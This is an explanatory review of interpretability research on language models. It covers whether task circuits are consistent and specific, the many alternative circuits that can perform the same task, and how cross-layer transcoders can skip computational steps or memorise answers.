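Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits are consistent and specific. They call a circuit consistent if mostly the same parts recur from prompt to prompt, and specific if a task depends on its own circuit more than on the circuits of other tasks. They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, and three kinds of multiple-choice question (the colours of objects in a passage, easy science exam questions and hard science exam questions).

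With 1,000 prompts per task, patching every component separately would have taken too long, so Li and Subramani used two methods that estimate all the effects from a few runs. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) gives each component c a score:

score(c) = (change in c's activation between the clean and corrupted prompts) · (average gradient)

The gradient measures how fast the output score changes as c's activation changes, and is averaged over several points between the two prompts. Relevance patching (RelP) uses the same product but replaces the gradient with a signal that distributes credit for the output backwards through the model, keeping the total credit the same from layer to layer.

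The highest-scoring 10% of units on prompt i form that prompt's circuit, Cᵢ. The task's circuit, S, contains every unit that appears in at least half of the 1,000 prompt circuits. If the scores were random, each unit would appear in about a tenth of them and S would be empty. Li and Subramani then computed three quantities:

- reuse = average over prompts of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|
- necessity = (accuracy after ablating a control set − accuracy after ablating S) / accuracy of the intact model
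- specificity gap for task A = (accuracy lost on A by ablating A's circuit) − (average accuracy lost on A by ablating another task's circuit)

Because removing any large part of a model does some damage, the control set is a random choice of the same number and types of units from outside S. The researchers ablated units by setting their outputs to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts per task. They did this twice, first with attention heads and MLP blocks as the units (234 to 1,188 per model), then with single neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model). In the table, reuse is the median over models and tasks, and the other two columns are means.

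| Units and method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of components are consistent across prompts but hardly specific to a task. With EAP-IG, ablating a task's circuit does far more damage than ablating a random set, but ablating another task's circuit does almost as much. Circuits made of neurons are specific, but the neurons that recur across prompts make up only about 4% of any one prompt's circuit. The contrast also held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

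Addition is a partial exception. Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into a shared part and the parts exclusive to each task, this time counting only components that appear in every prompt's circuit. Ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the shared part did the most damage, and ablating a task's exclusive components hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

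Some of the overlap follows from the choice of unit and circuit size. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, and a 10% circuit contains 24 components. EAP-IG ranks MLP blocks so highly that they make up nearly all of the circuit, and any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22. The circuits for logic and IOI were identical in the Gemma models. But the choice of unit and circuit size can't explain all of the overlap. In the Llama and Qwen models, whose circuits contain many more heads, the shared components still made up 45–49% of the two circuits combined, compared with about 5% for random sets of the same size.

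Which units a circuit contains depends even more on the method used to find it than on the task. Li and Subramani compared circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, which ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical circuits. At the component level, the index was only 0.23 for EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task, but 0.56 for two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. In a library that mixed circuits from different methods, some apparent differences between tasks would therefore come from the methods.

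### Why smaller units do not settle the matter

Researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning, which could make features a better compromise. Li and Subramani tested them on Gemma 2 2B with published sparse autoencoders. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model and 91–100% for components, depending on the task. Most of the improvement over neurons came from addition alone. The feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and about a tenth of their size. However, neurons are parts of the model itself, so neuron circuits avoid an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

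For IOI, where reuse was low, 256 features appeared in at least half of Gemma 2 2B's circuits, and ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top features instead lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making that name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the indirect object differ between prompts.

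This is expected if many of those features represent particular names. The model could follow the same procedure for "Mary" and "Alice" while using different features. Low reuse is therefore weak evidence that the procedure varies, but it does mean that a fixed list of features can't describe the task. The description would also need a rule for which features take part on a given prompt, and the consensus circuit S can't express such a rule.

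### Whether the shared parts are general-purpose machinery

Circuits may overlap because a model learns some operations once and uses them for many tasks, much as many programs call the same library, so overlap is not necessarily a defect. Earlier researchers interpreted overlap in roughly this way. In 2024, Merullo and colleagues reported that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 medium's IOI circuit also served a task about coloured objects. In 2025, Mondorf and colleagues found that circuits for similar string-editing operations overlap and can be combined to explain more complex ones. But both studies compared related tasks. As Li and Subramani point out, a component that two tasks share may implement a common algorithm, or it may be something that every task needs.

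They looked for such general-purpose parts in Llama-3.2-3B by taking the 17 components common to its circuits for all six tasks, which were 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. To see what the heads do, they measured where each one attends from the last position of the prompt, using 16 prompts per task.

| Head | Attention to the beginning-of-text marker | Attention to the body of the prompt |
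|---|---|---|
| L4H10 | 76.2% | 9.6% |
| L9H21 | 42.0% | 38.9% |
| L15H18 | 14.4% | 73.7% |

L4H10 is an attention sink, a head that puts most of its attention on the start of the text regardless of what the text contains. L15H18 attends to the body of the prompt more than 99.9% of the model's heads do, and it attends especially to the parts the task depends on: the digits in addition, the truth values in logic and the names in IOI. L9H21 attends unusually strongly to the answer labels in the multiple-choice tasks.

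These patterns fit the idea of reusable components, especially for L15H18, which seems to fetch relevant content for very different tasks. But they are weak evidence, because an attention pattern shows where a head reads from, not what it writes or whether later components use that output in the same way in each task. The 14 MLP blocks, which make up most of the shared set, have not been analysed. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks may store knowledge or convert tokens into a useful form, but they did not test this.

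Superposition is a competing explanation for the shared MLP blocks. If two tasks use different features inside the same block, both circuits will include the block even though the tasks share no computation there. The neuron results favour this explanation, because no pair of tasks except the two sets of science questions had neuron circuits with a Jaccard index above 0.19 in any model. But those circuits contain only the few neurons that recur across a task's prompts, so they reveal little about what else happens in a shared block. Researchers would need to show that a block performs the same operation in different tasks to establish that it is general-purpose.

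Results are more encouraging for circuits made of connections between components. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) used EAP-IG to find such circuits for ten tasks in five models, then compared their connections and tested whether one task's circuit could support another task. Circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were similar despite the different vocabulary. The circuit for spelling out the same expression without calculating it was different. Arithmetic circuits were also largely separate from circuits for grammar and word meaning, even when the arithmetic and language tasks both involved working out which parts of an expression belong together.

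This is compatible with Li and Subramani's result, because two tasks can use the same MLP block but connect it to different heads. It suggests that a list of connections could distinguish broad abilities that a list of components doesn't separate. It doesn't show that each task has only one such list.

### Many circuits that perform the same task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for alternative circuits. Most of their experiments used GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges (connections) when each head and MLP block counts as one component. They accepted only circuits that could perform the task with all other edges set to zero, and they call such a circuit a sheaf.

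Their search learns, for every edge, a probability of keeping it. It adjusts these probabilities to reduce a total loss:

total loss = fidelity loss + λₛ · sparsity loss + λ_c · completeness loss + λₒ · overlap loss

The fidelity term rewards performing the task, the sparsity term penalises keeping many edges, and the completeness term rewards circuits whose removal leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task. The λs set the weight of each term. The new overlap term is the sum of the probabilities of keeping edges already in an earlier circuit, divided by the total number of edges. It pushes each repeated search towards a circuit with different edges.

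For IOI, this produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each ranked the correct name above the other name on every test prompt. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 distinct edges across both circuits. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. For eight other benchmark tasks, the pairs of circuits overlapped by 5.1–11.0% and had accuracies between 91.3% and 100%.

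Chen and colleagues also found different circuits without the penalty. They ran the IOI search 20 times from different random starting points, and only 20 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, compared with 11 when they used the penalty. Other search methods were also unstable. ACDC, for example, removes edges one at a time, working backwards from the output. Changing the order in which it visited the heads within a layer changed the circuit, even though the heads are numbered arbitrarily.

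Backup heads are one source of alternative circuits, but Chen and colleagues argue that the circuits they found are present and active even while the model runs normally. Their completeness test complicates this claim. Removing circuit A from the model leaves 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46.2%, about the level of guessing. So B can do the task when all other edges are inactive, but not when the 96 edges it shares with A are missing and about 30,000 other edges are active. The two circuits are therefore not independent copies that could each keep the full model working.

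### How much the alternatives have in common

Even if a task has no unique circuit, all its good circuits might share a small core. Chen and colleagues found that the 11 edges common to their 20 IOI circuits reached over 90% accuracy on their own. They then searched within those 11 edges and found a three-edge circuit that reached 86.7%. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the values of head L10H7, and from L10H7 to the output.

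L10H7 is a negative name mover, so it lowers the logits of the names it attends to. This suggests how three edges could be enough. The circuit has no connection to the head's queries or keys, so the head should give every position equal weight. The repeated name would then contribute twice, and the head would lower its logit more than that of the name that occurs once. If so, the circuit uses real parts of the model but gets the answer by a shortcut, without any of the signalling between heads in the original account.

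Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model needs this core. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. When they banned all three edges from the search, it found no good circuit for IOI as a whole. It did find good circuits when they split the prompts into one set where the recipient's name came first and another where it came second. They conclude that no edge is indispensable. But the split makes the task easier, because if the recipient always comes first, a circuit can succeed by copying the first name without detecting which name is repeated. The banned edges may still matter for the whole task.

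Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose that each edge e adds a fixed contribution r(e) to the final output score, so that a circuit C produces

r(C) = sum of r(e) over the edges in C

The number of possible circuits grows exponentially with the number of edges, so many different sets of edges must make nearly the same total contribution to the output. If the model scores the correct answer well above the alternatives, small differences between these totals don't change the prediction. The argument requires the edges' contributions to be approximately additive, which is doubtful for a task with interactions as large as those in indirect object identification (IOI). It also proves only that such circuits exist, not that the model relies on each of them.

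Fewer circuits qualify for a task when they have to reproduce more of the model's output. Using a method called Edge Pruning, Chen and colleagues found IOI circuits that overlapped by as little as 6.4% when the circuits only had to choose the right name. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap rose to 34%. Circuits that pass this stricter test also include computation that has little to do with choosing a name.

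Circuits for the same task can also vary within a small region of the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports 330 circuits for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, found by varying the search settings. Together they used only 464 of the 32,491 edges. Only 94 of those 464 edges appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and only seven appeared in more than 80%.

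The phrase "the circuit for a task" is therefore misleading. Chen and colleagues think that discovered circuits are meaningful, but that each is only one of many ways to perform the task. A catalogue of circuits would need to record the search method, the form of ablation and the standard each circuit had to meet. Otherwise, two researchers could submit circuits that share almost no edges, and nobody could tell whether they had found two mechanisms or described the same one twice.

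### When one task contains several mechanisms

The task may also be the wrong unit of analysis. Circuit searches usually average each edge's score over all the prompts in a dataset and return a single circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when the prompts in a dataset involve two mechanisms. In one experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they mixed addition problems with an entity-binding task, in which the prompt lists the object in each box and the model has to name the contents of one box.

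| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit failed on entity-binding prompts and the entity-binding circuit failed on addition prompts, but the circuit found on a mixture of the two was faithful to both tasks. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. It was therefore mostly a merger of two mechanisms, which its high faithfulness score did not show. Researchers could miss the same problem on a larger scale if they merged many circuits and checked only that the result was faithful to every task.

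Rai and colleagues then looked for mixtures within ordinary tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter while keeping the same rule for the correct answer. For variants i and j, they compared two circuits on j's prompts:

shortfall = faithfulness of j's circuit on j − faithfulness of i's circuit on j

They counted a failure only if the shortfall was larger than expected from sampling variation. They made 136 comparisons between pairs of variants across three models.

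| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, a circuit found by asking about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such prompts, but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. The 86 one-way cases are harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may only partly overlap. Comparing edges doesn't resolve this, because the median Jaccard index was almost the same for pairs that transferred one way (0.55) and both ways (0.54).

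As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before looking for circuits. They record which edges matter on each prompt, cluster prompts with similar patterns, and run an existing search on each cluster. The clustering separated different tasks completely. For the seven pairs of variants with no transfer, it led to clearly different circuits in four cases and weakly different ones in a fifth, compared with two cases for random grouping. For the other pairs, it was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also set the number of variants in advance, which they could not do with an unfamiliar dataset. They treat the clusters as hypotheses to test. A global account would need a method like this to find boundaries that can't be seen from task names.

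### Circuits that change with the wording

There may be no natural point at which to stop dividing tasks more finely. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that circuits for individual prompts fall into groups by template, with substantial overlap within a group and almost none between the two groups compared. Since people can phrase a task in endless ways, the paper concludes that a comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal". Kisako and colleagues found that circuits were much more stable when they reworded arithmetic problems, but they averaged over 500 pairs of prompts for each version, which may hide differences between individual prompts.

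One could instead explain each prompt separately, rather than each task. Wu and Barez (2026) tried this in *Query Circuits* and found that a prompt's circuit is often hard to identify from that prompt alone. On IOI in GPT-2 small, circuits of 1,000 edges derived from single prompts recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while a circuit of the same size derived from the whole dataset recovered about 65%. In one case, the circuit derived from a prompt failed on that prompt, but circuits derived from similar prompts succeeded on it. Wu and Barez attribute these problems to noisy gradients and to scoring edges individually, which ignores their combined effects.

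They therefore generate nine paraphrases of each prompt, derive a circuit from every version, and keep the one that best reproduces the model's output on the original. To avoid the extreme percentages that faithfulness scores can reach on single prompts, they use a measure that stays between 0 and 1:

score = 1 − min(|Y(model) − Y(circuit)| / |Y(model) − Y(corrupted)|, 1)

Here Y is the output score of the model, of the circuit, or of the model on a corrupted prompt. On questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, circuits with 1.3% of the edges of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored about 0.6 on average. Without paraphrases, circuits needed 51.7% of the edges to reach that score. Compact circuits for single prompts therefore exist, but picking the best of ten circuits also favours those that match the output by luck.

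To check for luck, Wu and Barez compared the circuits they had derived for one IOI prompt. Each had 500 edges, and all of them shared 66, far more than expected by chance. The circuit for the whole dataset also contained those 66 edges. They took this as preliminary evidence that the circuits are variants of a common mechanism. Different circuits can certainly implement the same procedure. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a similar finding across separately trained networks, which learned the same algorithm for a mathematical task but represented it differently depending on their random starting point. But the 66 shared edges might carry only information common to IOI sentences, like the 256 features in Gemma 2 2B that Li and Subramani could ablate without any loss of accuracy. Ablating the shared edges on new IOI prompts would help to distinguish these two explanations.

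## Features and computations spread across layers

Circuit searches assign each attention head, MLP block or sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature to a single layer, but nothing in training forces a computation to fit inside one layer. A model may spread one step across layers 10, 11 and 12. A method that examines one layer at a time would then find three incomplete pieces, with no sign that they belong together. This spreading of one feature or computation over several layers is called cross-layer superposition, and it is one of the five hurdles on Chris Olah's 2024 list.

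### Why one computation may occupy several layers

The residual stream makes it easy for layers to share work. Take two neighbouring MLP blocks and ignore the attention heads between them. If x is the stream before the first block, the two blocks together add

MLP₁(x) + MLP₂(x + MLP₁(x))

If the second of two MLP blocks mainly uses information that was already in the residual stream x before the first block, their combined output is close to MLP₁(x) + MLP₂(x), which is what a single block with the neurons of both would compute. The blocks then effectively work in parallel, even though they run in sequence. Deep models have many layers available for this. Qwen3-8B has 36, so if most of its circuits need only three or four dependent steps, there are around ten layers for each step, and the spare depth can serve as extra width.

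Layers can also cancel each other's interference, as neurons within a layer can. Suppose A and B are two properties of the input, each 1 when present and 0 when absent. Layer 10 writes A + B along some direction, and layer 11 writes A − B along the same one. The residual stream now holds 2A along that direction, a feature that depends only on A. A dictionary trained on layer 10's output would find only a fragment of this feature, one that responds to either property, and a dictionary trained on layer 11's output would find another fragment, a contrast between the two properties.

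Dictionaries trained on the residual stream at different layers tend to contain duplicate features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that a direction stays in the residual stream until a later component cancels it, so each later layer's dictionary can learn it again. A feature written in layer 3 of a 36-layer model could appear in more than 30 dictionaries.

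Nobody knows how many features a model could hold by spreading them across layers. *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (2024) compares two models, one with half as many neurons as the other. For the smaller model to match the larger one's capacity in this way, the number of features spread across layers would have to grow more than proportionally with the number of neurons. The explanation requires this growth, but the comparison is not evidence that it occurs in any model. For a single layer, theorists have proved limits on how many features a given width can hold if their values are to remain readable. Shi and colleagues found no such published limit for features spread across layers. Deriving one would first require specifying the joint representation whose dimensions would replace the width of a single layer.

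### Persistence, amplification and joint formation

A feature can appear in many layers for different reasons. It may persist because one layer writes it and later layers leave it unchanged. Later layers may also amplify it by reading it and writing more of it. Or several layers may each compute part of it from earlier information, without using the parts computed by the others. Only this last case, joint formation, is cross-layer superposition in the strict sense.

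Measuring how much each MLP block writes along the feature's direction distinguishes persistence from amplification and joint formation. Distinguishing amplification from joint formation requires an intervention, which means removing the first layer's contribution from the residual stream before the later layers read it and then measuring what they write.

| Case | What later blocks write along d | What they write after the first share is removed |
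|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Nothing | Nothing |
| Amplification | More of the feature | Much less, or nothing |
| Joint formation | Their own shares | About the same as before |

Self-repair through layer normalisation can obscure the result, so an experimenter should hold the normalisation fixed. The feature's direction may also change gradually from layer to layer, in which case measuring along a fixed d would miss part of the feature.

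A multi-step circuit, in which one layer computes an intermediate feature and a later layer uses it to compute a different one, can look like amplification. In both cases, blocking what the earlier layer passes on disrupts the later layer's work. To tell them apart, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, suggest comparing the directions in which the two layers write. A nearly right angle is good evidence that the earlier layer computed a distinct intermediate feature rather than part of the final one. A smaller angle is weak evidence either way, because distinct features in superposition also overlap.

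### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary research note from Anthropic, introduced the crosscoder, an early attempt to give a feature one entry for all its layers. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder whose features can read from and write to several layers. In the "acausal" version, each feature reads all the layers at once. In causal versions, each feature reads one layer and writes to that layer and later ones. Causal versions are better suited to circuits, because a feature that reads the final layers can't explain how the model computed those layers' activations.

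On an 18-layer model, the acausal crosscoder had a lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of features. At large compute scales, however, it needed about twice as much training compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Many of its features had substantial decoder vectors in most layers, and the directions of these vectors changed gradually across layers. Lindsey and colleagues considered this consistent both with cross-layer superposition and with features that form early and are then amplified, which leaves open why these features span many layers.

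To trace circuits, Anthropic's researchers moved to transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, so its features can stand in for the block's computation. A per-layer transcoder does this for one block. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature reads at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

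Let xₗ be the residual stream that layer l's features read, and yₗ the true output of that layer's MLP block. The encoder Eₗ gives the feature activations aₗ, and the decoders D give the predicted output ŷₗ:

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = sum of D(k, l) aₖ over all layers k up to and including l

JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. D(k, l) holds the vectors that layer k's features write to layer l. Training minimises

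loss = sum over layers of ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² + λ · sum over features of tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises having many active features. aᵢ is the activation of feature i, and dᵢ is the vector formed by joining all of that feature's decoder vectors end to end. The settings λ and c control the size and shape of the penalty. The function tanh rises almost in proportion to its input at first and then levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature receives about the same penalty however strong it is.

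A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is resource-intensive because it needs a decoder from each layer to itself and to every later layer. A 36-layer model therefore needs 666 decoders, compared with 36 for per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. They replaced the MLP blocks with the CLT and used the resulting replacement model to build attribution graphs, which show how active features influence one another on a given prompt.

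The benefit is clear on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, the graph contained a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT replaced this chain with features in layer 1. In Ameisen and colleagues' comparison, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Shorter paths are easier to read. They are also easier to trace, because a long chain breaks if the dictionary lacks even one of its features.

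The seven-step chain is a case of amplification. If the model passes the Copenhagen feature from layer to layer, a single cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature that writes to every layer produces the right outputs but misrepresents what causes them. Ameisen and colleagues raise this problem. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the city and country features then reinforced each other. The CLT graph shows none of this. If the model contains the same loop, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful, meaning that it reproduces the model's activations by a different mechanism.

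### How a CLT can skip a step

Merging seven copies of one feature loses some detail. Merging two different steps of a computation would be a more serious error, and Lange and colleagues showed that a CLT can make it. They set the weights of a small model by hand so that they knew its mechanism exactly. The model has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each +1 or −1, and has to detect whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. Its first MLP layer has four neurons:

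e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the others alone. If a differs from b, one of e and f is 1 and the other is 0. If a equals b, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron,

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

which is 1 only when both pairs differ. Each of the nine quantities has its own direction in the residual stream, so this model has no superposition of any kind. It computes its answer in two steps.

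Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly using only eight first-layer features, and its second-layer features never activated. Four of the eight each activated on one of the four inputs with a positive answer, and wrote the correct values for both layers directly. The other four activated when a pair matched and cancelled unwanted output. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same model also reconstructed it perfectly, but their second-layer feature read only e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

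It is easy to see how one step can replace two. The expression

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

is 1 when a and c are +1 and b and d are −1, and 0 on the other 15 inputs. Four such expressions, one for each input with a positive answer, always give the correct i. They amount to a lookup table.

The two mechanisms behave differently under intervention. If an experimenter erases e, f, g and h before the second layer reads them, the real neuron always outputs 0, whereas the CLT's account implies that erasing them would make no difference to i. The mechanisms can also give different outputs on new inputs. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the real model gives e = 2 and i = 1, but all four lookup expressions give 0. A global account has to hold under interventions and on unfamiliar inputs, and perfect reconstruction on the training inputs does not guarantee that it will do either.

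### Why the sparsity penalty favours shortcuts

Lange and colleagues argue that the CLT's training objective encourages this behaviour. The penalty uses the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. If one feature writes a vector of length r to each of N layers, the concatenated vector has length r√N. If N separate features each write one vector of length r, their lengths total rN. For nine layers, that is 3r for one feature and 9r for nine. The tanh in the penalty favours the single feature even more, because it levels off once the feature is strongly active, so further decoder vectors add almost nothing to the penalty. In CLTs that instead keep a fixed number of the most active features, extra decoder vectors add no penalty.

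An early feature that is already active can therefore replace computation in later layers with little increase in the sparsity penalty, whereas a faithful account needs a new feature at each step, and each one adds to the penalty. The same incentive leads a CLT to merge a jointly formed feature into one entry, which is what CLTs were built to do. Because the objective doesn't distinguish between the two cases, Lange and colleagues suspect that handling cross-layer superposition efficiently and representing intermediate steps faithfully may fundamentally conflict.

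One objection is that shortcuts usually require far more features. If the toy task had n pairs instead of two, the two-step circuit would need 2n + 1 neurons, but a lookup table for the final answer would need 2ⁿ entries. For ten pairs, that is 21 neurons against 1,024 entries. The size of the dictionary limits such a table, but the penalty does not, because it applies only to active features and at most one entry is active at a time. Lange and colleagues accept that lookup tables may be impractical for the richer computations of real models, so a CLT would have to keep more of the intermediate steps. But a dictionary with millions of features has room for many shortcuts, especially on common inputs.

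### Evidence from language models

Showing that CLTs skip steps is harder in a language model, because nobody knows the model's true circuits. Lange and colleagues offer three pieces of indirect evidence, which they call preliminary.

The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, each with 10,000 features per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. The per-layer transcoders, which were also trained jointly, had similar numbers in every layer, so the imbalance doesn't simply reflect the model's activations. The CLT would show this imbalance if its early features replaced computation that the model does in later layers, but features that several layers form together would also produce some imbalance.

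In a comparison of published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the positive contribution to the most likely token in the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graphs came from features in the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders the contribution grew steadily with depth. Different teams trained the two dictionaries, so some of the difference may come from their training methods.

The third piece of evidence is a single case, Gemma 2 2B's completion of the MIT licence, a standard software licence. The licence contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and the model predicts "sell" with near certainty. The per-layer transcoders showed two groups of features working together, one promoting forms of "sell" and the other promoting present-tense verbs. The verb features also activated on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none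 of 20 control prompts, so they were not specific to the licence. Suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling", and a similar intervention worked on an invented licence. The CLT had no counterpart to them. Its graph ran almost directly from the words of the prompt to the output, as though the model had only memorised the text.

The experiment with the verb features is good evidence that the model responds to those directions. It doesn't establish that the model relies on them for this prediction, and Lange and colleagues concede that the CLT's account could be right.

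Per-layer transcoders can't settle the matter, because they can be unfaithful too. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from August of that year, gives an example with a single layer. The layer turns each number in a list into its absolute value, which takes two neurons per number:

yⱼ = ReLU(xⱼ) + ReLU(−xⱼ)

A transcoder trained on random lists finds these neurons easily. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs the same list, p, which had 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an additional feature that detected p and wrote out the whole answer. The layer treats p like any other list, so the transcoder had memorised an answer that the model computes. It learned this feature because reproducing the layer's computation on p takes three active features, while using the memorised answer takes only one. Such memorised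 features appeared when the data was repetitive and the sparsity penalty was strong.

Olah's example applies directly to the MIT licence, which appears in a great many places. A CLT might memorise the licence for that reason, whether or not the CLT also tends to skip layers. The case is therefore a reason to doubt the CLT's account, but it doesn't show whether memorisation or layer-skipping is responsible.

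### How much features write to later layers

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured how much CLT features actually use their ability to write to later layers. For each feature, they computed

ratio = (sum of squared lengths of its decoder vectors for later layers) / (sum of squared lengths of all its decoder vectors)

A ratio of 0 means the feature writes only to its own layer. The study used two publicly available cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), one for the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B and one for the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, and examined four layers of each. It also checked how closely each feature's encoder matched that of a single neuron in the layer the feature reads from.

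Most features that did not match a neuron had ratios above 0.8. In late layers, a separate group of features matched neurons and had ratios of around 0.5. Features that matched a neuron more closely wrote less to later layers, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model.

A feature that wrote equally to every layer available to it could also have a high ratio. In the Gemma model, a feature in layer 18, counting from 0, can write to eight layers, so its ratio would be 7/8, or 0.875. A ratio above 0.8 therefore shows that features write substantially to later layers, but not that they write more to distant layers than to nearby ones.

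Shabalin and Piotrowski take the correlation as a sign that the connections to later layers are unfaithful. They rely on a separate result for per-layer transcoders, in which they compared a transcoder's Jacobian (the table of how fast each output changes with each input) with that of the real MLP block. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the two had a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. The features that matched neurons alone gave the same similarity, while the rest reached only about 0.05. If CLTs behave the same way, the features that write most widely also least resemble what the model does.

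That step is uncertain because they did not measure Jacobians in the CLTs. Cross-layer superposition would produce a similar correlation, since a feature formed by many neurons in several layers would match no single neuron and would have to write to several layers. They call the CLT results preliminary and limit them to these two models.

### Changing how CLTs are trained

If the penalty is the cause, it might help to add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors separately, as Lange and colleagues suggest. The penalty for writing to N layers would then be N times as large as for one layer, instead of √N times. They also suggest letting each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a five-layer window would reduce the number of decoders from 3,240 to about 400. However, a CLT could still skip steps within the window and would need several entries for a feature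 that spans more than five layers. Lange and colleagues have not systematically tested either change.

Olah tried a different remedy on the absolute-value example, which was to penalise the transcoder for having a different Jacobian from the real layer:

penalty = ‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

In the real layer, each output depends only on its own input. The memorised feature makes the first three outputs depend on all of the first three inputs, so the penalty detects it even though the outputs are correct. Computing the full Jacobians would take a great deal of computation, but comparing their effects on random vectors gives the same result on average. The penalty removed the memorised feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah doesn't recommend matching the Jacobians exactly, because he expects superposition to add patterns to the real layer's Jacobian that an explanation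 should leave out.

The same penalty, applied layer by layer, should also expose the step that the CLT skips in Lange and colleagues' model. On inputs with a positive answer, the real second layer responds to changes in e, f, g and h, while the CLT's prediction for that layer does not. But the penalty would also count against a CLT that correctly merges a jointly formed feature, since each real layer responds to its own input in that case too. Jacobian matching therefore doesn't remove the conflict between the two aims.

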